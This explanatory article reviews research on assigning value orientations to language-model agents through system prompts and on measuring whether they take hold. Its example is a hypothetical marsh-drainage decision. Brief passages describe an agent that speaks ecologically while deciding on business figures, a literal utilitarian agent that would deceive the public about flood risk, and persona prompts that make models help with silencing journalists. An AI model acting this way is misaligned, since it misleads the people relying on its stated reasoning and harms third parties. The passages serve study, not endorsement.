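# Assigning value orientations to language-model agents through system prompts

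## What does it mean to give an agent a value orientation?

A value orientation is a general, ranked concern, such as concern for total human welfare or for ecosystems, that guides choices across many situations. Developers and researchers can assign one to a language-model agent by writing it into the system prompt, the text that the model receives before a conversation begins and that sets out how it should behave. Social scientists use such agents as stand-ins for survey respondents, policy modellers use them as stakeholders in simulated disputes, and companies use system prompts to give a product a character. The method takes only a few sentences and no training, but it is unclear what exactly the agent acquires.

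In a hypothetical case, a regional authority must decide whether to approve a plan to drain 200 hectares of marsh and build 900 homes. The marsh holds back floodwater from a town downstream and is the region's last breeding site for a species of wading bird. The authority gives the same model the same file twice, changing only the system prompt. One prompt instructs the model to choose whatever produces the greatest total welfare. The other instructs it to give weight to living things and ecosystems for their own sake, even when no person benefits.

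A model that follows the utilitarian prompt has to weigh the benefit of the homes against the harm of the flood risk. The birds count only through their own well-being or the pleasure people take in them. Under the ecological prompt, the loss of the breeding site counts against the plan in itself. The two prompts can therefore lead to opposite rulings, but they can also lead to the same one, because a large enough flood risk gives a utilitarian sufficient reason to keep the marsh. A single ruling against drainage is thus weak evidence of the value behind it, and a model with no value prompt might have ruled the same way.

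*Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting close to this one, in which language-model agents play the institutions that make land-use policy. The agents' decisions feed a numerical model in which simulated land users compete for land and produce crops, meat, carbon storage and recreation. Each agent's prompt typically contains the role's name, its behavioural attributes and guidelines for its decisions. Values matter in such a model because real land managers differ substantially in their values, beliefs and objectives, and these differences shape how they use the land, according to field research reviewed in *Empirical behavioural heterogeneity shapes the dynamics of an agent-based land use model* (2026). Yet simulations that sort managers into types mostly encode their visible practices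 and leave out their motives.

### The model, the prompt and the agent

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. Repeating this step produces whole answers. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The model can then continue a text in the style of almost any kind of writer. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example answers and ratings, so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Post-training also helps form the model's default values, which are those it shows when no prompt calls for particular values.

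A developer can give a model a value orientation, such as ecological concern, through a system prompt or through training. A system prompt is text at the start of the input that leaves the model's weights unchanged, and another developer can replace it in a minute. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, trained ecological concern into the weights of an open model by continuing its pretraining on documents about the joint welfare of humans, the biosphere and AI. They then gave the trained model a contrary system prompt to see whether the prompt could undo the effect of the training.

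An agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as choosing, calling software tools, negotiating or remembering, and not only to answer questions. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world on a grid, the system prompt describes the environment, its physical rules, the available actions and the reply format. At every step, a separate user prompt gives the agent what it perceives, the messages it has received, its memory and its available moves, and the agent must reply with one action. In a set-up like this, an assigned value is a few sentences among pages of other material.

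A model's persona is the character it presents, whether a prompt assigns it or training left it as the default. Values are usually only one part of a persona. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) built one persona from each of about 1,200 respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a 100-word biography, a position on two scales of cultural values, and a randomly chosen communication style, which made it more or less persuasive and more or less receptive. If such an agent argues against a higher retirement age, the biography, the values or the style may be responsible, and finding out which requires a comparison that removes one of them.

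### Values, goals, rules, roles and traits

Most of this research borrows its theory from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* gives the standard definition of values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which serve people as guiding principles. An ordinary goal, such as finishing the marsh survey by June, lapses once someone meets it, whereas a concern for ecosystems continues to apply to later decisions. A rule such as "approve no building within 50 metres of a river" settles only the cases it names. Schwartz similarly distinguishes values from norms, which usually refer to specific actions or situations.

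The ranking is just as much a part of the definition. Nearly everybody favours both housing and birds, so a prompt that tells an agent to care about nature, without specifying what nature takes priority over, leaves out what would decide the marsh case.

Roles are harder to separate from values, because a role suggests values without stating them. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) used both kinds of prompt. Some named a position ("You are the CFO of a large corporation."). Others stated a concern, such as a wish for more consistent climate policy, without naming a job. These drew on the German Environment Agency's typology of environmental attitudes. When a prompt gives only a role, the values come from whatever the model's training associates with the job, and they may include some that the developer never considered. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, telling models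 they were tax accountants moved them towards a human-centred view of the biosphere.

A payoff table already ranks outcomes, so an agent that also receives a written description of its motives may have conflicting instructions. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) varied the two separately. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, each with two possible moves; the industrialist, for instance, could pollute or produce cleanly. All agents kept their role labels, but in some conditions the prompt also described the stakeholder's identity and motives, while in others it told the agent only to act strategically. The agents either saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of moves or had to infer the incentives from the story. Some designers prefer payoffs. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for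 Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) found system prompts less effective than payoffs at shaping behaviour. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) gives each simulated decision-maker both a utility function, which scores every feasible decision, and a prompted character with goals and concerns.

Values also differ from personality traits. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, by Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, describes traits as how a person tends to think, feel and behave, and values as what motivates them. For example, a creative person does creative things, while someone who values creativity wants to be creative but may never manage it. Across 60 studies, the paper found consistent but generally not large links between traits and values. An agent can satisfy a trait prompt ("you are warm and talkative") largely through its style, whereas a value prompt calls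 for a particular choice when two good things conflict.

### Schemes for specifying a value

Schwartz's list of ten values is a common starting point. The theory first appeared in full in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with evidence from 20 countries, and it derives the values from what people need as organisms, what social interaction requires and what groups need to survive. The ten are:

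- self-direction, meaning independent thought and action
- stimulation, meaning novelty and challenge
- hedonism
- achievement, meaning success by social standards
- power, meaning status and control over people and resources
- security
- conformity, meaning restraint from acts that upset others or break norms
- tradition
- benevolence, meaning the welfare of people close to oneself
- universalism, meaning the welfare of all people and of nature

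Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours share a motivation and opposites conflict. One axis sets power and achievement (self-enhancement) against universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). The other sets self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) against security, conformity and tradition (conservation, in the sense of resisting change). Hedonism shares something with both openness to change and self-enhancement. Researchers can check whether an agent that takes on universalism also moves away from power, as the circle predicts.

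The ten values are too coarse for the marsh case, though. Universalism covers both total welfare and the good of ecosystems, so the utilitarian and ecological agents could have the same profile. A later questionnaire covers 19 narrower values and scores concern for people and concern for nature separately. Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave it to models in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*.

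Moral philosophy sorts orientations by what makes an act right. Act utilitarianism, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, judges an act by the welfare it produces, and Kantian deontology judges it by the rule it follows. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses these definitions. A deontological agent might refuse to drain a marsh because an authority had promised a town that it would be kept, even if draining it would produce more welfare. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) built utilitarian and deontological versions of GPT-4o to study their effect on the people who talk to them. Because a person can care a great deal about both consequences and duties, or little about either, it used 20 dilemmas that give each person two separate scores instead of a place on one scale. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) used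 ten framings, including virtue ethics, egoism and altruism, with an unframed default as the control.

A utilitarian prompt still has to say whose welfare counts. Bentham included animals, but if the prompt doesn't mention them, whether the agent considers their welfare depends on the model's defaults. Environmental ethics addresses the same question. On an anthropocentric view, nature matters for what it does for people. Biocentrism, which the philosopher Paul Taylor defended, holds that every living thing has a good of its own. Ecocentrism, which goes back to the forester Aldo Leopold's "land ethic", locates value in wholes such as species and ecosystems. A prompt that says "Put nature first" doesn't specify which of the last two views the developer wanted, and they can conflict. If foxes are eating the eggs in a colony of waders, an ecocentric agent may approve a cull to save the colony,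 while a biocentric agent has to consider the good of each fox.

Environmental psychologists, following work by Paul Stern and Thomas Dietz in the 1990s, ask instead why a person cares about the environment. An egoistic orientation is a concern for the costs and benefits to oneself, an altruistic one for those to other people, and a biospheric one for those to other species and the biosphere. One resident might oppose the drainage to protect their own cellar, another to protect the town's cellars, and a third to protect the birds. A questionnaire about the plan would not distinguish them. An offer to build a flood wall would distinguish the third resident from the other two, because it would protect the cellars but not the birds.

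Social value orientation comes from the study of games and bargaining, and it is the only one of these schemes that reduces to a number. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, state it as an angle:

θ = arctan(V_other / V_self)

V_self and V_other are the values attributed to oneself and to others. Equal values give an angle of 45 degrees, and placing no value on others gives an angle of zero. The usual labels are altruistic (high concern for others), prosocial (a balance), individualistic (concern for oneself) and competitive (a wish to come out ahead of others). In Lin and colleagues' simulation, each agent considers only actions that keep the angle within the range for its assigned type, then picks the one that best satisfies its own desires. A utilitarian in a two-person game would be at 45 degrees rather than at the altruistic end, because utilitarians count themselves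 the same as everyone else. The angle specifies how much others matter but not who counts as an other, so it leaves out the marsh unless someone first decides to count birds as players.

### Who assigns values, and what for

Social simulation studies give agents values for quite different purposes. Atif and colleagues wanted personas that could represent particular survey respondents, so their project would fail if the personas were a poor likeness of real people. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up a community of 25 agents that work in three factories and must consume resources to survive. They strengthened or weakened one Schwartz value at a time and observed what happened to the group. A poor likeness to real people would hardly matter here, because the study was not trying to represent a real population.

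Policy games like Manoranjan and Gaikwad's use personas to give a simulated dispute the conflicts of interest found in a real one. Deliberation systems assign opposed values so that there is a disagreement to reconcile. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses 25 pairs of conflicting personas, with instructions such as maximising personal gain or adhering to proven, traditional methods, and another language model judges whether the two sides have agreed on one concrete plan. Planners also have a reason to assign ecological values, because other species cannot represent themselves at a hearing. The participants in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026) discussed AI as a mediator for non-human species and focused on what makes such representation legitimate in a real decision.

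Companies can write a brand's commitments into a product's system prompt. Northen and Wang's contrary prompt imitates a bad case of this. It instructs the model to open every answer with warm language about sustainability but to base its decision on the near-term business figure.

### What one can ask about a prompted value

Suppose the authority adopts the ecological agent, and the agent recommends keeping the marsh. Each of the several conclusions a reader might draw from this needs its own evidence.

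Atif and colleagues distinguish instantiation from retention. Instantiation is whether an agent expresses its assigned values when first deployed. Retention is whether values that the agent did express remain recoverable over repeated discussions, and persona drift is the gradual failure of retention. An agent that never took up a value cannot lose it, so a low rate of drift is compatible with a simulation in which most agents had the wrong values from the first message. Atif and colleagues found that early failure was far more common than drift.

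Expressing a value is also different from acting on it. A model's stated preferences are what it says it values, and its revealed preferences are what its choices imply it values. Researchers call the difference between them the value-action gap. Under the greenwashing prompt above, a perfectly obedient agent would talk like an ecologist while approving the drainage. This mismatch could be detected only from a record of the agent's decisions, not from an interview.

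A further question is whether the prompted values represent genuine preferences. The phrase has two senses, which call for different evidence. In one sense, the preferences are those of the people the persona describes. If the prompt describes a smallholder who puts nature first, the test is whether real smallholders of that kind would decide as the agent does. An agent can express an ecological value, act on it and keep it for a hundred turns, and still be a caricature, because real people who put nature first also have mortgages and neighbours to consider.

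In the other sense, the preferences would belong to the model itself. *Utility Engineering* (2025) attributes utilities to models, which are numerical scores for how much a model favours each outcome. It then checks whether the model's free-form answers pick the outcome with the highest score, for instance when the model has to name the one painting it would save from a museum fire. Following a value prompt is poor evidence that a model has such preferences, since the same model may follow the opposite prompt a minute later. Even a stable pattern of choices would establish a preference only in the sense of a consistent ranking. Tests of choices cannot settle on their own whether the model has anything at stake in getting what it ranks highest.

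## How is a value orientation written into a prompt, and how is it checked?

A developer can name a value in one word or spell it out in a page of rules, and the choice determines how much the model has to infer. The table gives seven forms, each with an example for an agent that should put nature first.

| Form | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "You are an ecocentrist." | The meaning of the word and its rank among other values |
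| Label with a definition | "You value nature, meaning the health and survival of species and ecosystems." | How far nature outranks other goods |
| Numerical rating | "Importance to you, from 1 to 6: nature 6, tradition 3, wealth 2." | What a gap of four points means in an actual choice |
| Pre-filled questionnaire answer | "Asked whether you care for nature, you answered: very much like me." | All the other answers |
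| Decision rule | "Reject any plan that destroys a species' last breeding site. Of the rest, take the cheapest." | The facts, and a ruling on anything the rule leaves out |
| Biography | "You grew up beside the marsh and have counted its birds for thirty years." | The values themselves |
| Updated value state | "Your concern for the marsh stands at 5 out of 10. You have just approved a road across it. What is the figure now?" | A new figure after every action |

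The prompts become more explicit up to the decision rule. A rule is the easiest form to check, since anybody can see whether the agent broke it, but it gives no guidance on cases it doesn't name. A rating is less exact than it looks, because the agent can't work out from a 6 and a 2 how many jobs a hectare of reeds is worth. A pre-filled answer relies on patterns in the training text, where people who say they care for nature also tend to give certain other answers, and the model can continue the pattern. Value Anchor prompts similarly set one leading value and let the model infer the rest. Researchers have compared the output of these prompts with human data.

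A biography in a prompt may not state any value. For example, a biography of someone who has counted birds for thirty years suggests ecological concern, but it also suggests age, patience and attachment to one place, and the agent may act on any of these. Demographic detail can also weaken a value that the same prompt states explicitly.

### A value that changes as the agent acts

All these forms except the updated state are fixed text. In the simulation by Lin and colleagues, called ASVO, the prompt fixes only a social type, such as prosocial, and the program recalculates the agent's current orientation at each step. Every agent has eight desires, including comfort, with scores from 0 to 10 and an expected level for each. After an agent called Alice acts, the program asks the language model how her comfort has changed. The model might move it from 5 to 7, and a follow-up question asks whether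 that change is reasonable. The model also estimates the desires of the other characters, including any that Alice can't currently see. The program then computes a satisfaction score for Alice and another for the people around her:

S = (1/N) Σ (D_current − D_expected) + δ

N is the number of desires, D is the score for each, and δ is a constant that keeps S positive. The program uses the two scores as V_self and V_other to compute Alice's angle of social value orientation. If the angle leaves the range for a prosocial agent, the program rewrites the next action prompt to steer her back, for example by adding a reminder to consider herself as well. The model then proposes several activities, such as discussing revisions with Charlie or working alone, and predicts how each would change the desires and the angle.

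This design makes the assigned value visible at every step, but the angle compares how satisfied each party seems to be, which is slightly different from measuring concern for others. If Charlie has a good day for reasons unrelated to Alice, her angle rises and she looks more altruistic. The constant δ also affects the angle. The program caps each difference at 4 points either way, so δ must exceed 4 to guarantee a positive score. If Alice is on average half a point above her expected levels and Charlie is one point above his, her angle would be 63 degrees without the constant. With a δ of 5, it is 47 degrees, close to an even balance.

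### Drafting a utilitarian and an ecological prompt

The marsh case shows how much a short prompt leaves open. A first utilitarian draft might read:

> Choose whatever produces the greatest total welfare.

An example with invented figures shows the gaps. One unit is what a household gains from a year in a new home, so the 900 homes yield 900 units a year. The town downstream has 4,000 households. Draining the marsh raises the yearly chance of a serious flood by two percentage points, and each household loses 10 units in a flood. The expected loss is 4,000 × 10 × 0.02, or 800 units a year. The plan has an expected net gain of 100 units a year, so the agent approves it.

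That ruling depends on how the agent interprets points the draft leaves open. The ruling counts only people. If the agent also counts animals, and draining the marsh harms them by more than 100 units a year, it should refuse. The word "total" means summing over individuals, but it doesn't specify how to treat risk. An agent that plans for the year in which the flood comes would put the loss at 40,000 units and keep the marsh. The result also depends on the period counted. If the drained soil sinks and the added risk doubles after 30 years, the plan loses 700 units a year from then on, so it gains 3,000 units over 30 years but loses 46,000 over a century.

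The draft also sets no absolute limits. If the agent could secure approval by understating the flood risk to the public, it would have to do so for a gain of 100 units if it followed the draft literally. A model whose training made it honest would probably refuse, and would then score lower on a strict test of utilitarian behaviour because of the honesty its developer wanted.

An ecological draft has gaps in the same places:

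> Give weight to living things and ecosystems for their own sake, even when no person benefits.

Suppose the builder offers to flood 300 hectares of farmland to make a new marsh. The draft covers both living things and ecosystems, but the offer might benefit the species while drowning the voles and hares living there. The agent accepts if it values habitat by total area, since 300 hectares is more than 200, but refuses if it treats each ecosystem as irreplaceable. The new reeds might take fifteen years to suit the birds, a delay that could be acceptable over a fifty-year horizon but not a ten-year one. Under the instruction to "give weight", enough homes could outweigh the loss of the last breeding site. The draft doesn't specify how much weight, so an agent that gives nature one percent of the weight in its decision has followed it.

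More careful versions would settle these points:

> Choose the plan with the greatest expected total welfare over the next 100 years. Count all people and all animals that can suffer, and count equal suffering equally. Never deceive anyone to bring a plan about.

> Rank the survival of species and ecosystems above human income and below human life. Judge plans by their effects over 100 years. Count a new habitat as a replacement only once the species breeds there. Never approve the loss of a species' last breeding site in the region.

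Both have drawbacks. The ban on deception isn't strictly utilitarian, since an act utilitarian would deceive whenever that produced more welfare. A developer therefore has to choose between an agent that follows the theory exactly and one that is fit to deploy. In the ecological version, the last sentence decides the marsh case by itself, so the case no longer tests whether the agent adopted the ranking.

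### Does the wording make a difference?

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, compared several ways of writing a value into a prompt. They either addressed the model in the second person ("You are a person attributing extremely more importance to power") or used the third person to introduce such a person's answers. They included or omitted a definition of the value, and put the text in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. They tested everything in English and Japanese on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

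After each prompt, the model completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire 50 times. The questionnaire describes 40 people and asks how similar each is to the respondent. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the control score was:

C = mean score on items for the assigned value − mean score on all other items

A score of 1 would mean the highest marks on the assigned value and the lowest on all others. For Schwartz's ten values, Gemini scored highest in both languages with a second-person system prompt that included a definition, reaching 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Japanese. Without the definition, it scored 0.73 and 0.62. Adding a definition in the same position raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.58 to 0.59, and its best English score, 0.68, came from a third-person prompt without one. A developer therefore can't assume that the best wording for one model will be the best for another.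 Wording also mattered more in Japanese, where a third-person system prompt without a definition lowered Gemini's score to 0.34.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. The researchers dropped any combination in which at least a tenth of the items had no valid answer on the first run. For the ten values, Claude produced scores for only two of the eight English prompts and one of the eight Japanese ones. The averages for the three models therefore cover different sets of prompts, and the missing prompts are the ones that drew the most refusals.

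The score also has two weaknesses. First, the definitions come from the same theory as the questionnaire, so a definition of power that mentions wealth tells the model how to answer an item about being rich. Adding definitions may therefore raise the score partly by helping the model with the test. Second, the score treats all values other than the assigned one as equally irrelevant. In Schwartz's theory, someone who puts universalism first should also care about benevolence, its neighbour on the circle, but this raises the second term and lowers the score. That may partly explain why the models did better on four broad groups of values than on the ten single ones, which Sakamoto and colleagues attribute to broad concepts being easier for the models to grasp. In their main experiment, agents with similar values rated each other as more trustworthy after a conversation than agents with opposed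 values did.

Hyland and colleagues worded their prompts as a label plus three descriptors, chosen partly by automatic word similarity. Some descriptors were strange, such as "moral philosophy" and "ethical motive" for the hedonist persona, and "fairy" for the persona that did not value power. GPT-4o-mini still scored far higher on hedonism with the hedonist persona than with a neutral one, so the label probably accounted for most of the effect. Bad descriptors could still ruin a persona. The prompt described the persona that did not value achievement as "incapable" and "stupid", and that persona gave the lowest marks to nearly everything.

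The prompts otherwise worked as the theory predicts. Each persona scored higher than the neutral one on the value it affirmed, or lower on the value it rejected. Personas that rejected self-direction or stimulation also ended up close to those that affirmed conformity and tradition.

A bare ethical label worked less well in open discussion. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three GPT-4o agents discuss the ethics of a technology with groups of engineering students. In pilot sessions, instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague or convoluted answers, so the team replaced these instructions with characters. The deontologist became Hoon Park, a philosophy student who stresses duties and worst cases, and the prompt gave him an age, a writing style, an ethical background and a set of value priorities. The answers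 became more specific, but the team made these changes all at once and ran no controlled comparison, so the value priorities might have been enough without the character.

The two findings are compatible, because answering a questionnaire only requires the model to recognise statements that fit a label, while in a discussion it has to work out what the label implies for a new case.

### What questionnaires show

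A language model gives somewhat different answers each time, so a single completed questionnaire is unreliable. Hyland and colleagues ran their questionnaire 700 times on GPT-4o-mini with no assigned value. The average scores settled after 150 to 200 runs, and by about 300 the standard error, a measure of how imprecise the averages are, was below 0.03. They used 300 runs from then on, whereas an earlier study by Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues had used ten per model.

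They also compared five ways of presenting the 57 items: one at a time in separate prompts, all in one prompt, or one after another in a single conversation, with a shuffled version of the last two. They judged the results by Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to items about the same value rise and fall together across respondents, or here across runs. Alpha was acceptable for 16 of the 19 scales when all items were in one prompt, and for 13 when those items were shuffled. It was acceptable for 15 scales in a conversation, shuffled or not, and for none with separate prompts.

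Hyland and colleagues conclude that a model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values. A more mechanical explanation is that answers to separate prompts are independent draws from the same model. The random variation in one item is then unrelated to that in another, and alpha falls to about zero however stable the underlying value is. When the items share a prompt, the model can match its later answers to its earlier ones, so a high alpha shows only that the answers within one reply are consistent, which is not enough to establish a stable value.

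Changing the model to GPT-3.5-Turbo shifted 14 of the 19 scores, and wording the items in the feminine shifted eight. A value profile is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the model and the item wording.

A more basic limitation is that a questionnaire can test little more than comprehension. Hyland and colleagues told the model what its personality was and then asked it to rate how well each statement reflected "the personality given to you". A model that has understood the prompt will pass. Passing shows that the model took in the prompt correctly, which is evidence of instantiation in a thin sense. It doesn't show what the agent would give up for the value, because agreeing on a form that nature matters requires no sacrifice.

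### What judges show

When there are thousands of longer answers to check, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Lin and colleagues used judges to rate their agents for naturalness and human-likeness. In the school setting, the agents averaged 4.80 for naturalness and 4.82 for human-likeness, against 4.36 and 3.94 for the best of four rival designs. However, the same four models served as actors and judges, so they may have given higher scores to prose like their own. The ratings also don't establish that an agent acts on its assigned value, since an agent assigned a competitive orientation could behave generously and still seem human.

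Judges can also mistake style for values. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measure the two separately. Persona-adoption depth is high when the model identifies itself as the character and keeps doing so after being asked to step out of the role. Value drift is high when the persona changes what the model will do, such as whether it refuses to help with something harmful. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, scores both from 0 to 1.

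The clearest result comes from Berczi and colleagues, who varied the wording of a system prompt for GPT-4.1. When the prompt contained only "You are Lord Voldemort", persona adoption was 0.85 and value drift 0.18. When it also told the model to speak in his voice and answer every question in character, persona adoption rose to 0.99 and value drift to 0.64. Three other wordings that told the model to stay in the role produced similar drift, between 0.56 and 0.66. Naming the character was thus enough to make the model adopt his voice, but most of the change in behaviour required an instruction to answer every question in character. By analogy, "You are a utilitarian" might lead a model to talk about welfare without making utilitarian decisions, though the study did not test moral theories.

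How the model was given its persona also made a large difference. Thirty-two biographical examples in the conversation led GPT-4.1 to introduce itself as Voldemort, but its value drift stayed at 0.09. It refused to explain how a leader could silence journalists, though it gave advice when the persona came from the system prompt. Across personas and models, no case combined high drift with low adoption. Adoption also varied by model. Under a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B, mostly because it kept speaking as an assistant rather than because it refused.

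Berczi and colleagues had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, re-score four of the Voldemort versions. The largest change was from 0.64 to 0.58, for drift under the system prompt. The wording of the test questions mattered far more, so a study that replaces its judge but keeps leading questions checks the smaller source of error. Voldemort rationalised his claims in character 94% of the time with leading questions and 55% with open ones.

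The main gap for value orientations in general is that drift is defined only as movement towards harm. A Marie Curie persona scored close to zero even when the model adopted it fully. An ecological agent that reversed all its land-use rulings would probably score close to zero too. Measuring that change would require test items on which a utilitarian and an ecologist give different answers, neither of them harmful.

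### What choices show

Tests of a model's choices come closer to what a developer wants to know, and their results often differ from those of questionnaires. This value-action gap is partly a problem of measurement. Before concluding that a model doesn't act on its stated values, a researcher has to establish that the two tests measure the same thing.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and 47 people with the 40-item questionnaire and dilemmas based on 3,000 Reddit posts. Each dilemma offered four actions, each expressing a different Schwartz value. With no value assigned, the models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only 0.32. The correlation for people was 0.41, so they showed a similar gap between scores and choices. Each correlation was calculated from only ten values, so the exact figures are uncertain.

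Another explanation is that the choices may depend mostly on which action is sensible, which would account for how closely they agree. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and their choices correlated at 0.99 with the human average. If someone asks how to settle a family quarrel, for example, the option that expresses power may be bad advice whatever the adviser values.

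Huang and colleagues then assigned values by asking four models either to pick the action that best fitted a value or to act as a person who strongly holds it. The models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time on average and did slightly worse when playing the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The researchers call this role-play resistance. But a real person who values achievement doesn't always choose the ambitious option in a family quarrel, so the scoring may count realistic behaviour as an error.

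Choices had the advantage of depending less on the prompt's phrasing. Across five versions of each prompt, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% relative to their mean, and the unprompted choices by 2.5%.

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) made agents find the relevant options themselves, instead of presenting them side by side as a multiple-choice dilemma does. They built copies of six kinds of website, for shopping, flights, restaurants, car hire, hotels and property, and set 14 tasks such as buying milk or booking a flight. In the prompt, they told the agent that it was acting for a user called Sarah and gave it one of her values with a definition, one concrete preference such as vegan food, or neither. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, and 427 runs reached the final page.

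The assigned values affected the agents' behavior. Agents assigned universalism chose organic products, and those assigned tradition looked for family-owned cafés. Agents given an abstract value reasoned about what it meant on the page, while those given a concrete preference went straight to a filter. Sometimes the choice had little to do with the value. When nothing on the page suited innovation, for example, an agent could describe organic milk as innovative.

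Discount and best-seller badges interfered with the assigned values. Agents given frugality as a value consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Under a value prompt, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps in tasks with badges and 5.9 in tasks without them. DeepSeek and Claude also took significantly fewer steps in tasks with badges, while Operator's decrease was not significant. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so the comparison is partly between different tasks, but the effect held when the researchers controlled for task type.

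Some agents also stated the right intention and then did something else. One agent acting for a traditional user planned to look for long-established cafés, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Runs that matched the assigned value were on average 1.8 steps longer than those that contradicted it, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues read as a sign of more deliberation. The relationship is weak. They attribute 13% of the variation in the number of steps to how well a run matched its value, but their reported test statistic implies about 3%.

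These results need to be compared with runs in which the prompt assigned no value, because the agents in those runs already favoured cheap and highly rated products and always chose milk from the cheapest 40% of the range. A cheap purchase under a frugality prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt had an effect. The researchers also had to decide in advance which purchases would count as universalism. For flights they accepted low emissions or a short journey, but a user who cares about the welfare of airline staff would have chosen by other criteria.

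The software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. Agents run inside a harness, a program that supplies the model with tools, memory and standing instructions. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ranking of values could change when the same conflicts were presented as tasks to carry out instead of multiple-choice questions. Changing the harness alone also changed the results. With no value prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 4.1 on a ten-point scale for discomfort with ambiguity in a minimal harness and 8.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

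Dong and colleagues then tried to impose a new order on five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each of three models, they chose an order as far as possible from its usual one. An LLM judge scored the whole course of each task, including what the agent paid attention to and what it did. With the order in an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values landed in exactly the right place, barely above the average of 1 expected from a random order. This measure is strict, however. In GPT-5.4, the prompt moved care from fifth place to second, but this did not raise the score because the target was first.

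When the order was given in a skill, a set of instructions embedded in the harness, an average of 3.7 values were in the correct position. The skill itself may account for only part of the difference between skills and prompts, because the skills ran in fuller harnesses and the figure uses the best harness for each model.

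## What do agents do when told to be utilitarian?

An agent that follows a utilitarian prompt should accept some harms that other agents refuse. Studies of moral judgement often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, and count how often a respondent accepts the harm. This count is ambiguous because a respondent may accept the harm out of concern for the people saved or out of indifference to the person hurt.

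### Telling concern for welfare from indifference to harm

Process dissociation, a method from memory research, separates these two explanations. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) applied it to moral dilemmas. The method needs two versions of each dilemma. In an example from *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020), a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. In this incongruent version, swerving harms someone but saves more people than it hurts. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place. Swerving then does more harm than good, so a utilitarian and someone who refuses to hurt people would both reject it.

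The method assumes that a respondent decides by outcomes with probability U, the utilitarian inclination. When outcomes don't decide the matter, the respondent rejects the harm as such with probability D, the deontological inclination, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

U is the rate at which a respondent rejects harm in congruent dilemmas minus the rate in incongruent ones, and D is the incongruent rate divided by 1 − U. If a respondent rejects harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones, U is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and D is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Another respondent rejects harm in 50% of both. The ordinary count, which uses only incongruent dilemmas, gives the two respondents the same score. But the second has a U of zero, because they reject harm equally often whether or not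 it does any good.

Experiments on people support the distinction. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered only U, while increasing empathy raised only D. Ludwig and colleagues warn against treating either number as evidence of commitment to a moral philosophy. The later CNI model of Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, also allows for a general preference for doing nothing. In a discussion on Minds Online, a researcher who had applied this model to psychopaths reported that they were less sensitive than other people to both moral norms and consequences. Calling their judgements utilitarian would therefore be misleading.

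The same could happen to a language model. Training makes most models reluctant to harm anyone, and a utilitarian prompt might weaken that reluctance without making the model more attentive to welfare. The agent would then accept more harm and look more utilitarian by the usual count of its choices.

### A utilitarian model in conversation

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* used process dissociation to measure how talking to utilitarian and deontological versions of GPT-4o affected people. The researchers ran both versions through OpenAI's API so that participants could talk to them in real time. In a separate validation study, each version reliably gave answers that fit its assigned principles.

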